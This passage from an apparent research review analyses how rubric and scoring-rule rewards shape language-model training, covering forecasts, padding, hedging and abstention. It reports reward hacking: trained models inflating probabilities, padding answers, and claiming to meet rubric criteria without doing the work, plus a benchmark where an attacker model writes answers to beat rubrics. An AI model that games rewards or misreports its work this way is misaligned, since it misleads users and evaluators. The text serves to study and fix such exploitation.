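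This is compatible with the argument above, because training on the rubric changed how the agent searched and reasoned as well as the probabilities it gave. Better research can improve the agent's beliefs even when the reward doesn't make reporting them honestly the best strategy. The agent also outperformed its judge on 126 Polymarket questions, with a Brier score of 0.147 against 0.174. The comparison favours the agent, which had a better system for organising its notes, but it suggests that the agent learned more than which probabilities the judge scored highly.

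The gain depended on the set-up. Chai and colleagues also applied the rubric to an agent without the note-taking system, giving it one reward for a whole attempt instead of one for each stage of research. With the same training algorithm, the ForecastBench score barely changed, from 0.198 to 0.197, and accuracy on the Polymarket questions fell from 70% to 65%. A second algorithm, GRPO, improved both the score and the accuracy.

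Chai and colleagues also prove that stage-by-stage marks can be a less noisy training signal than the final reward while pushing the model in the same direction on average. The basic proof assumes that each mark equals the change in the expected final reward, and an extension allows small errors. If the final reward is a Brier reward, a judge would already need the event's probability to give such marks. The model would then do best by reporting the judge's probability, which is good by assumption.

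### Criteria that use the outcome or an expert's estimate

Adding the outcome to a rubric makes honest reporting possible to reward, but most natural ways of writing the criterion fail to do it.

As the previous section showed, a criterion that the forecast be "on the right side of 50%" elicits only which outcome the model thinks is more likely. All forecasts on the same side tie, so any other criterion can determine which one scores best. If the rubric also gives a point for a clear and decisive answer, a forecast of 99% may have the highest expected score.

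Now suppose the criterion is "puts at least 80% on what happened", and the model believes the event has probability p. A report of 80% or more earns the point with probability p, a report of 20% or less earns it with probability 1 − p, and anything in between earns nothing. A model with a belief of 0.6 maximizes its expected score by reporting at least 80%. If its beliefs are calibrated, such events will happen 60% of the time, so its reports will be overconfident by at least 20 percentage points. Like the previous criterion, this one elicits only which outcome the model thinks is more likely.

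A third option is to compare the reported probability with a reference, for example by requiring it to be "within ten points of the expert's estimate". Rubrics already include reference figures. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives a medical example in which an essential criterion requires the response to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, as the reference answer does. When the figure is a probability, the criterion rewards the model for guessing what the expert said.

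That guess can differ from the model's belief even if the expert is excellent. Suppose the expert on the interest-rate question has seen the bank's private minutes. The model thinks there is a 70% chance that the minutes point to a cut, in which case the expert will say 95%, and a 30% chance that they do not, in which case the expert will say 5%. If the model trusts the expert, its own belief should be the average, 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. A report of 68% is never within ten points of the expert's estimate, but any report of 85% or more is within ten points 70% of the time. The ten-point window therefore rewards guessing the expert's most likely estimate. Penalising the squared distance from the expert's estimate would make the average, which is the model's honest belief here, the best report.

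### Cautious words with an inflated number

Real rubrics mix criteria about the writing with criteria about the answer. Suppose a rubric awards seven points for form and caution: giving a base rate, citing dated evidence, naming a consideration on the other side and acknowledging uncertainty. It awards three more for putting at least 80% on what happened. If the model's belief is 0.6, it can still earn all seven points whatever number it states.

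| Report | Points if the event happens | Points if it does not | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 7 | 10 | 8.2 |

The honest report scores lowest on average. Even a report of 20%, which contradicts the model's own view of which outcome is more likely, scores 1.2 points higher. The highest-scoring response combines cautious words with an inflated number. It might say that the evidence is mixed and the decision could go either way, then end with "Probability of a cut: 80%". The prose would give a reader a better idea of the model's belief than the number would.

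Making the outcome criterion a small part of the total may not help. Once the model has learned the required form, every sampled response earns the same seven points. GRPO compares responses within a group, so those points cancel out and the outcome criterion alone determines which responses training favours. Adding a criterion that the words match the number would make the honest response better than this combination only if that criterion were worth more than 1.8 points.

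### A checklist that rewards honesty

The 80% criterion is flawed because a confident report gains points when it is right and loses none when it is wrong. Correcting this makes the checklist proper.

Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. If the report is above t, it earns 1 − t when the event happens and loses t when it does not. If the report is at or below t, it earns nothing. This works like a bet in which a report above t buys, for a price of t, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The expected gain from buying is

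p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

The bet is worth taking only when the belief is above the threshold t, which is also when an honest report is above t, so no other report can do better on this criterion, whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the gain is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8. A criterion that awards three points for a correct report above 80% would therefore have to deduct twelve for an incorrect one.

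With a single threshold, you can tell only whether the belief is above or below it. The criterion about the right side of 50% is in effect the case t = 0.5, with the points doubled and an amount added that depends only on the outcome. More thresholds locate the belief more precisely. Suppose a checklist has ten, at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and the model's belief is 0.7.

| Report | Thresholds passed | Points if the event happens | Points if it does not | Expected points |
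|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3.75 | −1.25 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 7 | 4.55 | −2.45 | 2.45 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.95 | −4.05 | 2.25 |

The honest report has the highest expected reward, although any other report above 65% and up to 75% ties with it. Adding thresholds narrows this range. With a threshold at every point between 0 and 1, the sum becomes an integral. A report of q passes every threshold below q, and each one contributes y − t, where y is the outcome. The total is

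∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2 = −½(q − y)² + y/2.

The first term is half the Brier reward. The second depends only on the outcome, so the forecaster cannot affect it. The Brier reward is therefore equivalent to a checklist with infinitely many criteria, each a yes-or-no comparison that a program can mark without a judge.

Mark Schervish established the general result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier version to 1966. The previous section used one direction of it, that proper rules are weighted sums over thresholds. The converse, that any non-negative weights on the thresholds give a proper rule (*Every pooling rule has its world*, 2026), matters more to someone writing a checklist. It means a developer can give extra weight to the thresholds at which users make decisions without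 creating an incentive to misreport. The rule is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023).

Even one threshold per question can be enough if the program draws it at random. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use this method to evaluate models that reveal only whether a probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Averaged over the random draws, the result equals the Brier score. But the random draws add noise. For honest reports of 70%, the paper's formula implies that an evaluator needs about three and a half times as many questions to measure the average score equally precisely. For the log score, the extra noise has no upper limit, because a confident mistake can produce an enormous penalty on a single draw.

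A proper checklist can stop favoring honest reports when the program turns points into a reward. In the ten-threshold example, the positive points total 5. Under HealthBench's formula, a report of 70% earns 4.55/5 = 0.91 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the result is −0.49, which the formula raises to 0. A report of 100% earns 1 if the event happens and also 0 if it doesn't. For a model with a belief of 0.7, the expected reward is therefore 0.64 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%. Even with a belief of 0.1, reporting 100% maximizes the expected reward.

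*CLR-voyance* (2026), a system that uses reinforcement learning to train models for hospital decisions, specifies the same cut-off for its rubrics. The cut-off does no harm to honesty if other criteria always keep the total above zero. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula avoids the problem altogether. It gives credit for avoided faults, which adds the same amount to every total, and divides by the sum of the weights, which only changes the scale, so the honest report remains the best.

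## Padding when the reward counts criteria met

The interest-rate forecast earned 8 out of 10 rubric points, losing two because it didn't mention any news that would change the forecast. Adding "A surprise in the next inflation figures would change this forecast" would earn those two points. That sentence is padding because it fits almost any interest-rate decision and the reader learns nothing from it, but the judge would be right to mark the criterion as met.

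Padding raises the expected reward whenever an extra claim has some chance of earning credit and carries little penalty. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth three points. If no criterion penalises errors or length, the claim adds 0.3 points on average, even if it is false. A model that maximises its reward will keep adding such claims until no criterion is left to meet.

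A single criterion against errors only partly fixes this. Suppose the rubric deducts five points if the response contains any false statement, and each extra claim has a 20% chance of being false. The first extra claim then lowers the score by one point on average and adds only 0.3, so it isn't worth including. But the deduction applies only once, and by the tenth extra claim there is an 87% chance that an earlier one has already triggered it. The tenth claim therefore lowers the score by only about 0.13 points on average, less than it adds, so a model that has already padded this much benefits from continuing.

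### Judges that give too much credit

A lenient judge increases the reward for padding because it also gives credit for vague claims. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In both fields they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses, but its grades did not affect the reward. On the untrained model's responses, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were criteria it wrongly marked as met.

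Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. Under the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points in medicine.

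The panel could have blind spots too, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. HealthBench scores also showed the same pattern as the panel's scores. In training with the weak judge, they peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain, while with the strong judge they held up until the end of training.

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied, or a claim that lacked its required explanation. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required point. For the interest-rate forecast, a judge making such errors might accept "central banks often cut when inflation falls" as a base rate, although it gives no number and no past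 cases. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

A model can also earn credit by stating that it has done the work. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that was given the rubrics and instructed to maximise the score. They then applied reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. When a question asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the response described a derivation without giving it and included a statement that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It received full marks, while another model's response that contained actual formulas received 0.648.

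After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses for claims of this kind. The researchers had the same judge mark the flagged responses again, ignoring such claims and quoting the text that met each criterion. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In another run, where the larger model had no instruction to maximise the score, the trained model learned to write outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" but did not include one. Marking those again lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362.

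How a model is prepared before reinforcement learning seems to matter. Wang and colleagues prepared a second model by training it to match the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on drafts the second model had written, so it never copied complete answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and its score barely changed on re-marking. They suggest that the answers the first model imitated contained occasional claims of compliance, which the reward then reinforced.

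### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

A judge can reward padding even when it applies the rubric correctly, as the inflation sentence shows. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require leaving something out, such as a false statement or an invented detail, carried 8.6%. The split in HealthBench is less uneven, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

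The rubrics mostly rewarded meeting presence criteria, and training improved this. In the medical run with the strong judge, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

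The researchers then had the three panel models compare the trained and untrained models' responses. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02.

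The instructions influenced this result because they required judges without a rubric to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The link between presence criteria and padding is a correlation, and the researchers trained only one model per setting. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher share of false ones. This suggests the model made more errors mainly because its responses contained more claims.

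### Why easy criteria crowd out important ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how developers combine criteria. When a program adds up points, a response can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. A correct decision about whether a patient needs an ambulance may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, although the reminder is far easier to produce.

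In the paper's experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics and scored in two ways. Coverage, the usual measure, is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the response gets the important decision right for the user. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, while responses became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

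The size of the drop depends on which model grades the responses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced these scores, agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the drop was 8 points instead of 28. Scores also dropped with a judge from a third family.

The incentive to pad existed before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Neither of these two effects stands out from noise, because rewording an answer without changing its meaning also moved the reward by about a point. A model could therefore omit the most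 important advice, name one more relevant item, and get a higher reward.

Results differed in other subjects. On a general measure of appropriateness, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. The paper doesn't establish why the writing scores rose.

### Which remedies change the incentive

Stronger judges and stricter marking instructions reduce undeserved credit, but padding that meets a criterion still earns credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In their science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against the untrained one when judges had no rubric. Wang and colleagues exposed the false claims of compliance by requiring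 the judge to quote its evidence, but they used this method to re-mark and evaluate responses, not to train a model.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that judges don't need to be so accurate, because training is robust to erroneous rewards. That could be true of some errors but not others. Random mistakes tend to cancel over many responses, whereas a model can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time.

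*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several ways of changing the reward itself, using the same medical prompts. All scores below are out of 100.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
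| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Groups of criteria, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark from the full list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups, plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Limiting length made responses 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness. Easy criteria were still worth the same points, and the model just had less room to meet them. These runs also penalized responses longer than 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but this did not prevent the fall in appropriateness. A strong penalty for departing from the original model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

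Grouping changes the incentive by giving credit only when a response meets every criterion in a group. Suppose five criteria share ten points. Under a plain sum, each is worth two points. In a group, the response gets all ten points if it meets all five criteria and none otherwise. If the response has an independent 60% chance of meeting each of the other four, meeting the fifth adds 1.3 points on average. If each chance is 90%, it adds 6.6. The model therefore gains most by completing a nearly finished group, while isolated facts earn little.

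Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Adding up the criteria met is therefore part of the problem, but, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue, the content of the criteria matters too. In science, grouping the original criteria helped little, and appropriateness improved substantially only after a model rewrote each group as a single requirement.

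Negative criteria also change the incentive. Each rewritten group had a failure clause, which cancels all the group's points if the response does something such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. Adding a criterion that rewards answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the plain sum and 6.3 under rewritten groups. But that criterion measures nearly the same thing as the test, so some of the gain was to be expected. Changing the weights, including a small deduction for unnecessary tests, did not help. No reward in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, because each group still adds points to the total, so adding material can still raise the score.

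*Eat Your Precision* (2026) goes further by checking whether each part of a response is both correct and necessary. A tenth false claim can then still lower the reward, which it can't do when a single criterion covers all errors. This reward gave shorter responses than the usual rubric reward, with similar coverage. The trained model's win rate against the untrained one rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on a set of medical prompts and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. Of the remedies tested, this one targets padding most directly and produced the largest gains.

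*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removed about 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. With half removed, a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model an average score late in training of 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4% when no criteria were removed, and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were removed. Removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none.

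Yang and colleagues show mathematically that, on average, dropping criteria only rescales a response's advantage over others to the same prompt, so the incentive to pad remains and the benefit is limited. Dropping criteria also adds noise, especially for responses whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. This noise may slow the model in learning shortcuts, though the researchers present that as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

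Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues had one language model write bad answers that passed a rubric and another revise the rubric to catch them. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on general chat prompts. Its length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% with the revised rubrics, 18.2% with the original ones and 15.6% before training. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the win rate was less than a percentage point higher with the revised rubrics than with the originals. The revisions mostly sharpened existing criteria, and in one test the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

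### Scoring rules and forecasts

A scoring rule neither rewards nor penalises extra prose, so under GRPO, two sampled responses that give the same probability get the same reward regardless of length. Extra reasoning can raise the expected reward only by leading the model to a better probability, which text written after the probability cannot do. A developer who wants short explanations has to reward brevity separately. If a response makes several scored claims and the program adds up their rewards, the number of claims can again affect the total, unless an uninformed claim receives zero reward.

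None of these studies measured padding in forecasts. Padding can raise the score under any rubric that adds up points for inclusion, but the effect may differ in size from the one in medicine. A forecasting rubric with four criteria and ten total points leaves far fewer ways to gain points by padding than a rubric with 26 criteria, and more text adds nothing once a response has all ten.

The wording of the criteria probably matters too. "Names a consideration on the other side" resembles the medical criteria that a model could meet by mentioning something. "States how many of the bank's last ten meetings ended in a cut, and adjusts from there" is closer to the science criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. But science responses still became less appropriate, because the model could add correct material that nobody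 had asked for.

Accuracy measures would not reveal the problem, because a Brier score is the same with or without padding. The most likely padding in a forecast is a general warning that events are hard to predict, similar to the medical disclaimer. This warning would leave the stated probability unchanged but make the reader less sure how confident the model is.

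## Hedging, abstention and false certainty

A model can also raise its reward by changing how confident it sounds. Suppose it answers "1912" to a history question and believes this is 90% likely to be right. It could report 50%, report 90% but word the answer vaguely, decline to answer, or claim to be certain. The table compares the average rewards for these responses with the average reward for honestly reporting 90%.

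| Response | Right-or-wrong mark | Brier reward | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912", 90% | 0.9 | −0.09 | Depends on the criteria |
| "1912", 50% | 0.9 | −0.25 | Same as honest, unless a criterion concerns the number |
| "Possibly 1912, though sources differ", 90% | 0.9 | −0.09 | Higher if a criterion rewards caution, lower if one rewards directness |
| "I don't know" | 0 | Undefined without a number | Anything from zero to full marks |
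| "Certainly 1912", 100% | 0.9 | −0.10 | Higher if a criterion rewards directness, lower if one rewards caution |

Under the Brier reward, if the model's belief is 90%, hedging at 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.16, the square of the 40-point gap between report and belief. Claiming certainty lowers it by only 0.01, because 100% is ten points from the belief. With a belief of 60%, hedging at 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.01 and claiming certainty lowers it by 0.16.

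If a model's answer is right nine times in ten, claiming certainty scores 0.01 more than honestly reporting 90% when the answer is right and 0.19 less when it is wrong. Claiming certainty therefore lowers the average score by only 0.01, a difference that training can easily miss.

Grading answers only as right or wrong ignores the stated probability, so the model has no incentive to state 90% rather than 50% or 100%. A rubric that gives a point for acknowledging uncertainty rewards cautious wording however confident the model is, and one that gives a point for a direct answer rewards sounding certain even when the model is unsure.

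The Brier reward is undefined when the model declines to answer, so the developer has to choose a reward for declining. A reward of 0 would be a mistake, because 0 is the best possible Brier reward and the model would learn to decline everything. A reward of −0.25 is safe, because an honest report has an expected reward of at least −0.25 whatever the model's belief. If the reward is between −0.25 and 0, declining is the best choice for some range of beliefs. With −0.09, for example, the model should decline whenever its belief is between 10% and 90%.

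### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests of language models mark answers as right or wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argues that this marking helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

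Their central result is that declining is never the best response when a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so giving that answer earns more on average than declining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected mark of 1/365. The marking also favours specific answers over vague ones. If a model can only narrow the birthday down to autumn, it does better on average by answering "30 September" than "sometime in autumn".

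Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess when unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower because it declined more questions.

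"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a judge scores responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The judge's instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user. A judge could therefore score an honest "I don't know" below an invented answer. Developers use benchmark scores to choose models and training methods, so this scoring can shape a model even if the benchmark is never used as a training reward.

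### Announcing the price of an error

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, which is a slip.) A model with belief p that answers therefore expects

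p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

The expected score for answering is 0.6 for a belief of 0.9, zero for a belief of 0.75 and −0.6 for a belief of 0.6. The model therefore does best by answering when its belief is above 0.75 and declining when it is below. This is the bet from the proper checklist, with both payoffs divided by 1 − t. Developers can also offer it as partial credit, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for declining.

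The same reasoning gives the threshold that any marking scheme sets, whether or not its designer intended one. If a right answer earns a, a wrong one earns b, and declining earns h, answering pays when

p > (h − b)/(a − b).

Right-or-wrong marking has h = b = 0, so its threshold is zero. On WildBench's scale, declining may score lower than a wrong answer. If so, the threshold is negative, and a model scores higher by answering even when it is sure the answer is false.

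Averaging the error-penalty reward over many thresholds can give a proper reward for stated confidence, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question presented with its scoring rule, although there are only three possible scores and no checklist. They tested whether open rubrics would change which methods look worth adopting. Four leading models of the time answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined to give an answer if the two disagreed. The table gives average scores without and with this check.

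| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with an announced penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it, but would adopt it if the penalty were announced.

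### Objections to the remedy

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models will not eliminate the problem, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. On these questions, right-or-wrong marking will always favour a guess over abstaining.

Another difficulty is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and the researchers accept that tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Ideally the penalty for an error would match the harm it does, so a made-up weight limit for a lift would be penalised more than a made-up acronym. But that harm depends on the user and the situation, and developers would struggle to agree on it. Stating a threshold at least makes the marking fair, even if the number is arbitrary.

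The three categories are also crude. In its simplest form, the scheme puts a biography with one wrong date in the same category as one with ten, and it has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912". Kalai and colleagues call their scheme a "false trichotomy" but consider it better than a false dichotomy. In some cases they prefer that a model decline to answer rather than state a probability, because it can sound absurd for a model to say it is 1/365 certain of a date.

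The most serious objection is that models may not follow the threshold. The four models in the *Nature* study declined more often as the threshold rose, but without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models hardly responded to the threshold in a study by Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main tests used 12 versions of four open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered it by 5.5 points.

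Models that declined more than 90% of questions had little room to decline more, which could hide some response to the threshold. That can't be the whole explanation, because four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions raised that share by at most 3.4 points. Moon also showed each of the 12 models its own answer with a stated probability that it was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. Their decisions still barely depended on the threshold.

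A model that often declines to answer isn't necessarily weighing its confidence against the stakes. It may also decline questions it could have answered correctly. With the extra line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. Moon compared this with a program that asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted that figure using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold itself. At a threshold of 50%, the program answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right.

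This suggests asking the model for a probability, for which a scoring rule is useful, and letting a program decide whether to answer. However, the adjustment may not carry over to new kinds of questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another about less popular subjects, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than if it had declined every question.

Training might also teach a model to follow thresholds. Moon trained one model on thresholds of 50% and 90%, and it answered 17% of questions at an unseen threshold of 30% but 31% at the stricter 50%. Training on four thresholds largely restored the expected pattern, in which the model answers fewer questions at stricter thresholds. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer 93% of questions at the 75% threshold, up from about 5%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right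 for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports better results from reinforcement learning, with fine control over the target and no separate program to decide whether to answer. The failures in Moon's experiments may therefore come from the training method used.

### Rubrics for questions the evidence cannot settle

Penalizing errors requires knowing which answers are wrong. Rubrics are often meant for questions where this is harder to know, and a badly written rubric can reward false certainty more strongly than right-or-wrong marking does. For example, the ivermectin rubric described earlier gave 100 points to an unsupported probability of 0.0% and 36 to an honest answer.

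The question required a single percentage, to one decimal place, stated without hedging and completely faithful to the evidence. No answer could do all of this, because the evidence did not support any percentage. Claude Sonnet's rubric turned the demands into criteria, with 15 points for a single number with one decimal place, 15 for using no uncertain language, 20 for stating 0.0% for prevention, and 20 for stating 0.0% or a figure near 50.0% for hospital patients. The remaining 30 points covered justification, consistency and use of the supplied documents. Notes for the judge specified that a refusal should get none of the first 30 points, so an honest answer lost 30% of the marks for its form alone.

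Qin and colleagues built the ImpossibleRubrics benchmark to measure how often generated rubrics fail like this. It has 169 tasks, each with a question that demands a firm conclusion and a small set of documents that cannot support one. In 41 tasks credible sources conflict, and in 26 the evidence is too thin. The rest involve false premises, missing citations, lists that nobody could complete, or evidence that other documents undermine. Each task has a certificate that states what an honest answer must say and which claims it must avoid.

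The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate or any hint that the question is unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks whether the high-scoring answer violates the certificate.

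The researchers count a rubric as exploited if the answer written to beat it violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. On the 150 tasks used to compare all eleven rubric-writing models, 8% of rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the best of the eleven, were exploited, compared with 26% from GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. Rubrics failed most often on tasks with thin evidence. For the three models with results broken down by task type, they failed on 52% to 60% of these tasks and on none of the tasks with false premises. Thin evidence is harder to handle because the rubric writer has no definite error to correct and is prompted by the question to fill the gap.

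The researchers also selected 45 hard tasks on which at least two of three reference models had written exploitable rubrics. The rates on these tasks ran from 36% to 98%, but they reflect the selection more than rubrics in general. Rubrics made from the certificates failed on none of the 45. This shows that a rubric can reward honest answers to these questions, but it is not an independent test because the verifier used the same certificates.

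A generic rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks. Rubrics tailored to each question failed more often than this for seven of the eleven models. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show an attacker which unsupported claim to make. When the rubric writer was told to reward faithful use of the evidence, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

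All these rates depend heavily on the verifier. One test reused 45 rubrics, the answers written to beat them and the judge's scores, and changed only the model that checked answers against the certificates. Claude Opus 5 found that 33% of the rubrics had been exploited, Gemini-3.8-flash 67% and GPT-5.6-sol 76%. The two stricter verifiers flagged every answer that Claude Opus 5 flagged. No independent person has settled the disputed cases, so the true rate could be well above the range of 8% to 26%, or the stricter verifiers could be enforcing minor requirements too literally. The evidence that generated rubrics sometimes reward false certainty is much stronger than the evidence on how often they do.

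A rubric's weaknesses also matter more when an attacker or a training process searches hard for them. In a small test without an attacker, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the rubric always gave the top score to an honest one, so the rubrics were good enough to choose among ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning is more likely to find the rubrics' faults because it tries far more than five responses and builds on whatever scores well. However, neither test trained a model on these rubrics.

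The benchmark's idea of honesty differs from the one used here, in which a report is honest if it equals the belief. A model could believe, based on its training, that ivermectin has a 3% chance of preventing infection. Stating 3% as its own estimate would be honest, but presenting it as derived from the documents would not be, since they contain no such figure. A forecaster needs to be able to give its own estimate without attributing it to the documents, so a rubric for forecasts should not penalise every number that the evidence fails to determine. It could instead require the forecaster to say where the number comes from.

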